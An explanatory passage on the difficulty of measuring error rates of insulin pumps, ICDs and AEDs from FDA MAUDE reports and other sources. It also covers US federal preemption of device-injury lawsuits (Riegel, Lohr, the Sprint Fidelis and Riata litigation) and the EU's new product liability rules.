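| Actual injuries per 1,000 users | 40 | 40 |

The pumps look equally dangerous by raw count. Per user, pump A looks 20 times worse, but allowing for unreported injuries makes the two equal again. Nobody knows what share of injuries is reported, and outsiders seldom know the number of users. The injury rate also depends on how long users have owned the pump. If pump A's users had owned it for only a month on average, its yearly injury rate would be 12 times higher than the table suggests.

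### Insulin pumps in MAUDE

Insulin pumps and their parts drew more reports than any other device in the decade from 2008, according to an Associated Press analysis that CBS News published. That ranking is weak evidence about their safety, because people wear pumps around the clock and call the manufacturer for replacements.

The reports are often poor evidence about causes. FDA received 16,849 reports on insulin pumps from 2006 to 2009, including 310 reports of deaths. In most cases nobody had described the problem with the pump or thoroughly evaluated the cause of death, according to MDedge's *News From the FDA*. The narratives had improved only somewhat by 2020. In a random sample of 2,429 reports on five pump models from the first half of that year, 92% mentioned a consequence for the patient, most often a glucose level above 400 mg/dL, but only half contained information pointing to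 a root cause.

Automated dosing makes the cause of an error harder to find, because the sensor, pump, infusion set and software all contribute to the result. It is easy "to blame the other device, or to blame the user," an expert named Kinard told Consumer Reports.

Ferguson and Lin (2024), in *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, used MAUDE reports to estimate adverse event rates for AID systems. They searched by device name for reports from 2016 to September 2023 and, after removing duplicates, found 101, of which 41 were coded as injuries and 60 as malfunctions. Medtronic's systems accounted for 97 reports, Insulet's Omnipod 5 for three and Tandem's t:slim X2 for one. Ferguson and Lin estimated the number of devices sold, because manufacturers keep their sales figures confidential, and assumed that only one event in 100 reaches MAUDE. Multiplying Medtronic's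 97 reports by 100 and dividing by an estimated 350,000 devices gave about 2,800 events per 100,000 devices, compared with 50 for Tandem.

These rates aren't credible. The 2020 sample was one report in five, so MAUDE received about 12,000 reports in six months on those five models, which included the t:slim X2 and Medtronic's 670G. A search that finds one t:slim X2 report in seven years has missed nearly all of that pump's reports. The comparison between companies is fair only if all companies' customers report equally often, though Ferguson and Lin argue that using the same correction for every company keeps it fair. Their Medtronic total also covers about seven years, while their Insulet total covers less than two.

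The share of reports coded as injuries also depends heavily on the search. It was 41% in Ferguson and Lin's sample. *PSUR Report*, a readout of FDA data on the site beudamed, lists 25,398 reports from July 2024 to June 2026 under FDA's product code for conventional insulin pumps, of which 6% were injuries and 94% were malfunctions. Reports under that code were down 43% from the previous two years. Pumps may have become more reliable, but many newer ones fall under a separate code for pumps that work with other makers' dosing software.

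### Defibrillators in MAUDE

In *Analysis of automated external defibrillator device failures* (DeLuca, Simpson and colleagues, 2012), two trained reviewers independently read all 1,284 AED reports in which a patient had died. A third reviewer settled disagreements, and a committee decided the cases that were still unresolved. The first two reviewers agreed on the most likely cause in only 55.9% of cases. In 149 cases the operator had disagreed with the AED's reading of the rhythm, and without a recording nobody can tell which was right. DeLuca and colleagues note that the reports are often incomplete and that there is often nothing to check them against.

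Recent work on ICDs shows how much reporting habits can distort a comparison between devices. Robert Hauser and colleagues counted four years of reports of inappropriate shocks from Boston Scientific's ICDs. They found reports for 3.5% of the subcutaneous devices distributed and 0.2% of the transvenous ones, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Monkhouse, Lambiase and Ahsan (2025) discuss this result in *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us*. In randomized trials, the ratio of inappropriate shocks is 1.6 to 1. These figures imply that an inappropriate shock was about 11 times more likely to be reported to MAUDE if it came from a subcutaneous ICD. The multiple is rough because the devices and patients weren't identical, but a gap that large is hard to explain otherwise. Monkhouse and colleagues suggest that doctors ask the manufacturer for help with the less familiar subcutaneous device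 and manage transvenous ones themselves.

Selective reporting also makes the consequences of errors look worse. Doctors removed the device in 29% of the reports about subcutaneous ICDs. Company representatives usually attend these operations, so a removal is likely to be reported, while a change of settings may not be. In the Enlighten registry of extravascular ICDs, which followed every enrolled patient, doctors removed the device from only three of the 48 people who had a needless shock.

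MAUDE is much better at showing that a failure can happen. Zeitler and colleagues found 15 deaths among the subcutaneous reports, four of them after the device induced VF and two after it failed to stop VF. They also found 57 cases in which the system shifted inside the body and then gave needless shocks. A trial might never include such a case, and one case is enough to start an investigation.

### Sources that know how many devices there are

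**Registries.** From 2006 to 2018, Medicare required US hospitals to enter details of many ICD implants in a national registry. Because the registry includes patients whose devices worked, Sana Al-Khatib and colleagues could show in 2011 that 22.5% of 111,707 people with a preventive ICD did not meet guideline criteria. MAUDE has no record of such implants when they go smoothly. But hospitals enter their own data in the registry, and the record normally stops when the patient goes home, before most device errors happen.

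A registry with longer follow-up can measure how often a fault occurs after doctors first notice it in single cases. *Incidence, implications, and management of sense-B-noise failure in subcutaneous cardioverter-defibrillator patients* (2024) did this across several centers for sense-B-noise failure, a rare cause of needless shocks from subcutaneous ICDs. Manufacturers often run such registries, and the centers that join may be better than average at using the device.

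In the PRAETORIAN trial, an independent committee judged each shock from the device's recording. *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* pooled PRAETORIAN with a similar trial, ATLAS, and reports a four-year risk of a first inappropriate shock of 9.6% with a subcutaneous ICD and 6.3% with a transvenous one. This settled a question on which MAUDE was off by a factor of ten. Trials can miss rare faults, though. The two trials together had about 4,700 patient-years of follow-up, so a fault that occurs in one ICD in 10,000 each year would probably not have appeared.

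**Remote monitoring.** Many ICDs send recordings from the patient's home to the manufacturer's network. Data from Medtronic's network showed that Sprint Fidelis leads were failing about three times as often as the returned leads suggested. Recordings also reveal errors that patients don't notice. Boersma and colleagues found 38 episodes of inappropriate pacing in eight Enlighten patients. Pacing is usually painless, so most of those patients would have had no reason to report it.

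The weakness of this method is that the company decides what its network collects and who may analyze the data. Patients whose ICDs never connect are not counted. The *2024 HRS perspective on advancing workflows for CIED remote monitoring*, from the Heart Rhythm Society, notes that surveillance by manufacturers depends on their ability to observe and report failures. It recommends putting device data in patients' health records, where researchers could pool them across companies.

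Insulin pumps can upload every dose and sensor reading. Tandem found that low blood glucose could be more common after bolus doses based on an automatically entered sensor reading. That finding depended on records of the many doses that did no harm, which nobody would report to FDA. The company owns the data, however, and people who give up on a system stop contributing. The record also relies on the same sensor as the controller, so if the sensor reads too low, the uploaded data look normal while the person's glucose stays high.

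Surveying users directly also counts people who had no problems. In *Insulin pump-associated adverse events are common, but not associated with glycemic control*, Ross, Gray and colleagues gave questionnaires to pump users and families at four New Zealand centers. But people forget minor faults, and those with complaints may be more likely to respond.

### Errors that leave no trace

Needless shocks are obvious when they happen, but a missed arrhythmia may leave no record. An ICD generally stores an episode only if its software detects one. If the VF waves are too small for the device to count, it may neither treat nor record the rhythm. Doctors rarely examine an ICD after a death, although the Swedish study of removed devices showed that this can be done.

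Some failures to treat don't count as malfunctions. An ICD that ignores a VT slower than its programmed threshold is working as the doctor intended, even if the patient collapses. Other failures can look like treatment. *Failure to defibrillate or cardiovert due to premature truncation of biphasic shocks* (Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes Medtronic ICDs that could cut a shock short, in one version delivering 12 joules or less. If a later shock works, the patient may remember the episode as a successful rescue.

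AEDs are the exception because many save the rhythm at every analysis, whether or not they advise a shock. These recordings let the Boston reviewers count untreated shockable rhythms, most of which the rescuers at the scene couldn't have known about.

A missed insulin dose is hard to define. Suppose an automated insulin delivery (AID) system gives 0.6 units an hour for five hours to someone who needs 1.0. It makes 60 decisions, each about 0.03 units short, and none would count as an error under any sensible definition. Together they leave the person 2 units short, enough to raise glucose by about 100 mg/dL.

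Researchers can count the consequences of errors instead. *Effect of Insulin Pump Use on Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a matched cohort study, reports that pump users had no lower rate of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) than people who inject insulin. A count of DKA cases mixes those caused by pump faults with those caused by illness or forgotten doses, and it leaves out insulin shortages that raised glucose overnight without causing an emergency.

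### What a usable rate would need

Error rate = errors confirmed by reviewers ÷ exposure

The right unit of exposure depends on the device. Years of use work for an ICD or an insulin pump, and hours of anesthesia work for a closed-loop system in the operating room. For an AED, the useful unit is the attempted rescue, because most AEDs sit unused for years. FDA's yearly count of AED reports can't be converted into a chance of failure during a cardiac arrest.

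Two error rates are comparable only if they use the same definitions. McIntyre (2025), in a presentation on PRAETORIAN and ATLAS, sorts inappropriate shocks by cause: misread heart signals, electrical interference and rhythms of the upper chambers. Counts in these categories are comparable only if reviewers also agree on borderline cases, such as a shock for a ventricular tachycardia that had just stopped by itself.

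Reviewers also need to look at times when the device did nothing. Suppose 1,000 ICDs record 20,000 fast rhythms in a year that they leave untreated. Reviewers read 1,000 of these at random and find two that needed treatment. The best estimate is 40 missed rhythms, or 4 per 100 device-years, but because reviewers found only two, the true number could be from about 5 to 140. A larger sample would narrow the range but still wouldn't include any ventricular fibrillation that the devices failed to record. Finding those episodes would require device readouts after death.

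The annual reports that FDA receives on approved devices already contain part of the denominator needed to calculate error rates, but the public can't compare those numbers with the reports in MAUDE.

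## Who is liable when an approved device causes harm

A lawsuit can force a manufacturer to hand over records that never appear in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for medical devices. In the United States, though, federal law blocks many patients' claims before the two sides exchange evidence. Whether the law blocks a claim depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

### Two Supreme Court cases

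Injured people normally sue under state law, for negligence or for a defective product. Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it. An explicit preemption clause in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bars states from imposing any requirement on a device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" federal requirements. Courts then had to decide whether the duties that juries enforce count as state requirements, and whether FDA's permission to sell a device creates federal requirements.

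*Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker lead that failed in 1990, after which Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery. FDA had let Medtronic sell the lead through 510(k) clearance, which checks whether a device resembles an older one. The Supreme Court allowed Lohr's suit, noting that a 510(k) review took FDA about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval (PMA). FDA had never required the lead to have a particular design, so a Florida jury could find the design negligent without contradicting the agency. The Court also found that the federal manufacturing and labeling rules, which applied to almost every device, were too general to displace state law.

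Five of the nine justices nonetheless accepted that a standard applied by a jury can be a "requirement". Justice Breyer gave the example of a federal rule that a hearing aid must contain a two-inch wire. A state regulator couldn't demand a one-inch wire instead, so he thought it would be odd to let a jury hold the manufacturer liable for not using one.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a doctor had inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond its rated pressure, and it burst. The US Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the catheter's premarket approval (PMA) blocked the Riegels' claims over its design and labeling. The FDA directly reviews the safety of a device with a PMA, and the manufacturer must then make it almost exactly as approved, so a state duty to make it differently would add to the federal requirements. Justice Scalia argued that a jury "sees only the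 cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients who benefited from the device are not in court.

Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after a series of device failures, and was unlikely to have ended their right to sue without mentioning it or offering other compensation. She added that courts had overwhelmingly allowed suits over approved drugs, though new drugs go through a review at least as rigorous as the one for devices. She would have let a manufacturer use its approval as evidence of due care for a jury to weigh. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but thought that the wording of the clause still covered standards applied by juries.

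### The claims that remain

States may still award damages when a manufacturer breaks a federal requirement, because the state's duty is then "parallel" to the federal one. *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) limits this route. Patients with bone screws in their spines claimed that a consulting company had lied to FDA to get the screws cleared. The Court rejected the claim because policing fraud against FDA is the agency's job. It also feared that companies facing such suits in 50 states would send the agency too much unnecessary paperwork.

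A patient whose device has a PMA therefore has to show three things:

1. The manufacturer broke a federal requirement that applied to the device.
2. State law already imposed the same duty, independently of the federal rule.
3. The breach caused the injury.

If FDA has approved a process in which the factory welds a part at 400 degrees, and the factory welds it at 300, a patient whose weld breaks has a parallel claim, because states have long held manufacturers liable for badly made products. A patient who argues that 400 degrees was too low has no parallel claim, because FDA approved that temperature.

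### The Sprint Fidelis suits

The welding example comes from the litigation over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, whose wires cracked and caused needless shocks. In January 2009, a federal judge dismissed the combined suits, which numbered about 1,200 according to MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009). That October, a state judge in Minnesota dismissed more than 600 others, according to Medtech Insight's *Judge Wields Pre-emption To Dismiss Medtronic Fidelis Claims*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the January dismissal in *In re: Medtronic, Inc., Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (2010).

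| What the patients claimed | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|
| Medtronic should have given stronger warnings | FDA had approved the wording, and a state duty to add to it would be an extra requirement |
| Medtronic kept selling the old lead after FDA approved a modified one | FDA had not told it to stop |
| Medtronic reported fractures to FDA too late | Only the federal government can enforce that duty (*Buckman*) |
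| The design was dangerous | FDA had approved the design, and nobody alleged that Medtronic sold a different one |
| Spot welds made the leads unreliable | The patients conceded that FDA had doubtless authorized spot welding, and named no specific requirement that Medtronic broke |
| Medtronic had promised that the leads were safe | A jury would have to contradict FDA's finding that they were |

The patients also argued that the recall had ended Medtronic's protection, and the court rejected that too. FDA had approved the Fidelis in 2004 as a supplement to its 1993 approval of an earlier lead, and the court gave the supplement the same force as an original approval. The Fidelis therefore got the same protection as a lead with years of trial data, even though Medtronic had not tested it in a clinical trial.

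The patients' lawyers made their case harder by seeking damages for everyone with a Fidelis lead, broken or not, on the ground that all the leads carried too high a risk. The majority called this "a frontal assault on the FDA's decision" and said that a patient with a specific defective device might have had a stronger argument.

Judge Melloy, who dissented in part, thought the patients faced an impossible test. They had to name the manufacturing requirement that Medtronic had broken, but those requirements were in confidential FDA files, and the copies they obtained were heavily redacted. He would have ordered Medtronic to hand over the full documents, at trivial cost, before the trial judge ruled. His argument is persuasive, because otherwise the claims that *Riegel* preserved could seldom be pursued in practice. Two months later, in *Bausch v. Stryker*, a case about a hip implant, another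 federal appeals court similarly didn't expect the patient to cite confidential specifications in her complaint.

The Fidelis patients still got some money. Medtronic (2010) announced a $268 million settlement on October 14, a day before the appeal ruling, without admitting liability. An order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dates the agreement to October 8, so both sides signed without knowing who would win the appeal. The settlement covered 8,100 people, according to Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits*. That averages about $33,000 each, before lawyers' fees and repayments to insurers.

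### The Riata suits

Patients with St. Jude's Riata leads, which had insulation that wore through from the inside, did somewhat better. In three Minnesota suits, a magistrate judge ordered St. Jude to produce its original premarket approval (PMA) application and early supplements. According to a ruling in one of these suits, *Rouse v. St. Jude Medical, Inc. et al*, FDA had approved 40 supplements to the original PMA by the time St. Jude made the last of the patients' leads.

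The patients could therefore allege specific departures from the approved process, including uneven insulation, wires crimped with inconsistent force, and faulty curing and sterilization. The judge still dismissed four of the five claims, MassDevice reported, but the Fidelis patients had lost all of theirs.

Outcomes elsewhere depended heavily on the court. A federal judge in Florida dismissed one patient's suit over a St. Jude defibrillator because it challenged the device's safety rather than alleging a breach of its approval, according to HarrisMartin's *Claims in St. Jude Cardiac Defibrillator Action Expressly Preempted* (2016). In California, a judge allowed a suit by Richard Connelly, who said that his Riata lead had shocked him 16 to 20 times while he slept (MassDevice). By then St. Jude had settled many of the other Riata suits.

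Courts disagree most about whether patients can sue companies that fail to report injuries to FDA, so a patient's claim can depend on where they live. HarrisMartin's *Failure-To-Warn Claim Involving St. Jude Riata Leads Survive Preemption Analysis in Pa* (2018) describes a ruling in favor of a Riata patient. The judge reasoned that state law had long required manufacturers to warn of dangers, so the claim did not depend solely on the federal reporting rule. Federal appeals courts covering the western states and Texas and its neighbors have accepted similar claims, while those covering Minnesota's and Florida's regions have rejected them. In *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), a case about an implanted pump for pain medication, Arizona's highest court held that patients cannot sue over a failure to report to FDA because state law recognizes no duty to do so.

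### The same dose from two pumps

Liability can depend as much on the approval route as on the place. Suppose two insulin pumps run identical software. Each gets a falsely high sensor reading and delivers three units of insulin that the user doesn't need, and the user has a seizure. The first pump has premarket approval (PMA), while the second reached the market through 510(k) clearance or the De Novo route.

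| The user's claim | Pump with PMA | Pump with 510(k) or De Novo |
|---|---|---|
| The software should have capped the dose lower | Federal law blocks it | A jury can probably decide |
| The manual should have warned about false readings | Federal law blocks it if the manual matched the approved text | A jury can probably decide |
| This pump did not match its specifications | Can go ahead if the user can identify the specification | Can go ahead |

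The FDA has cleared Medtronic's dosing software as a separate product and has also given premarket approval to a complete system that uses it. The same algorithm may therefore have different legal protection depending on how Medtronic sells it.

The entry in the De Novo column is "probably" because the special controls for insulin controllers apply to one type of device, unlike the general rules in *Lohr*, so a manufacturer could argue that these controls preempt state law. A tampon maker won with this argument in *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), where a federal appeals court held that FDA's specific warning rule blocked a claim for stronger warnings. But none of the special controls for insulin controllers sets a maximum dose, so the argument looks weak against a design claim. No appeals court seems to have considered the question for these devices.

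Liability is more complicated when a system combines several companies' products. In *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), a case about a hip implant, a federal appeals court judged each component by its own approval route. The same approach would let a patient using an automated insulin delivery system sue over the design of a cleared controller but not of a PMA-approved sensor, even if the two had together caused an overdose.

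Premarket approval (PMA) can protect a manufacturer from liability even when its pump delivers the wrong dose. In *Walker v. Medtronic*, a widow sued after her husband died of an overdose from an implanted pain pump. An early ruling, listed on LexBlog, left room for a parallel claim, but in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled for Medtronic, two to one. The approval documents described the pump as accurate to within 15%, but the majority held that this was not a formal performance requirement. Since the widow did not claim that Medtronic had departed from the approved design or process, she had no parallel claim.

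The same reasoning covers most needless shocks from an ICD. If the software misreads a T wave as a heartbeat and the device matches its approval, the patient can't sue the manufacturer for failing to write better software.

### What the 2015 order did for AED makers

Most AEDs came to market through 510(k) clearance, so before FDA ordered their makers to seek premarket approval, a bereaved family could argue under *Lohr* that an AED's design was defective. That changed for each model when FDA approved it, not when FDA issued the order, because *Riegel* protects a device "marketed in a form that received premarket approval" from such claims. For the Philips HeartStart Home, that protection would begin in June 2019. A family that bought a HeartStart in 2010 would therefore have a stronger design claim than one that bought the same model in 2020. Philips might argue that the approval covers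 both, but FDA had only cleared the older one when Philips sold it.

A rule that many AED makers opposed thus gave them a legal shield. The shield has an important gap, because most AED recalls came from faulty parts and poorly controlled changes. A device with a faulty part may not match its approved specifications, and parallel claims cover that kind of failure.

A separate law, the Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000, gives people who use an AED in a perceived emergency broad immunity from suits. Owners such as gyms have immunity too, but they can lose it if their failure to maintain the device causes harm.

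### Doctors who choose the settings

Preemption doesn't protect the doctor who programs an ICD, because the clause covers requirements for devices, not the quality of medical care. Under ordinary malpractice law, the patient must show that the settings fell below the standard of a reasonably careful specialist and that they caused the injury.

Both parts are difficult to prove. A short wait before treatment causes needless shocks, and a long one may allow more fainting, so either choice can look wrong afterward. Both sides can cite the 2015 consensus recommendations on programming. A doctor who left an outdated factory setting in place for years would be easier to blame than one who chose a long wait and recorded why.

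Manufacturers' representatives often help program devices, and their actions can make the company liable. In *Hurley v. Heart Physicians* (2006), a Medtronic representative lowered a teenager's pacemaker to 40 beats a minute when its battery was running down, and she later suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. Connecticut's highest court let the claim against Medtronic go to trial. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, but here a jury could find that the representative's conduct contradicted the company's warnings.

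### Should an approval end the case?

Supporters of *Riegel* argue that FDA's experts weigh a device's benefits against its risks for all patients, and that a jury hearing one injured person's case can't do that. After the Fidelis dismissal, Medtronic's chief executive, Bill Hawkins, said that FDA was the appropriate body to judge new technologies (NS Medical Devices). Different verdicts in 50 states could also push manufacturers toward designs that cause fewer lawsuits but work less well. For example, an ICD that withheld more shocks to avoid lawsuits over unnecessary shocks might miss more episodes of VF.

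Critics reply that the patient bears the whole loss from a mistake that FDA and the manufacturer both made. A former FDA chief counsel, whom Ginsburg quoted, wrote that even thorough review can't anticipate every risk of a device in long use. The failure rate of the Fidelis lead, for example, rose in the years after implantation. Without lawsuits, manufacturers also have less reason to look hard for such problems and disclose them.

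The argument for preemption is strongest when FDA has examined the feature that caused the injury. It is weaker for a supplement approved without a clinical trial, and weakest for a danger that the manufacturer discovered after approval. Ginsburg noted that *Riegel* had not settled what happens when a defect emerges later. Congress could also block suits over devices and compensate patients through a no-fault fund, as it did for childhood vaccines in 1986, but it has not done so.

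Members of Congress introduced the Medical Device Safety Act in 2008 and again in 2009 to restore state suits over PMA devices. Neither passed, nor did Ariel Grace's Law, a later proposal that followed injuries from the contraceptive implant Essure. Courts still apply *Riegel* broadly. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most claims against the maker of a cochlear implant. Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025) called the recommendation encouraging for manufacturers.

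### The European Union's approach

In the European Union, a certificate that lets a company sell a device doesn't stop patients from suing over its design. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and ICDs, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a group of devices has an abnormal risk of failure, national courts could treat every device in the group as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device had failed. The manufacturer would also have to pay for any replacement surgery needed to remove the danger. The Fidelis patients had made similar claims and lost.

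A new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It changes the position of closed-loop devices in several ways:

- Software counts as a product, whether a company builds it into a device or supplies it separately, so the developer of a dosing algorithm can be liable for it.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that comes from its own software update, or from its failure to supply a needed safety update.
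- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, they presume that the product was defective.
- Courts can also presume a defect or its link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.
- Compensation covers medically recognized psychological harm, which could include trauma after needless shocks.

The disclosure rule addresses the problem Judge Melloy identified, since a patient doesn't need to know a confidential specification before asking for it. Both pumps in the hypothetical case would face the same test, whatever their route to market. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that a legal requirement made the defect unavoidable, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit the second defense. Devices already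 on the market by December 9, 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, so for years European courts will apply different rules to patients with the same model of ICD.
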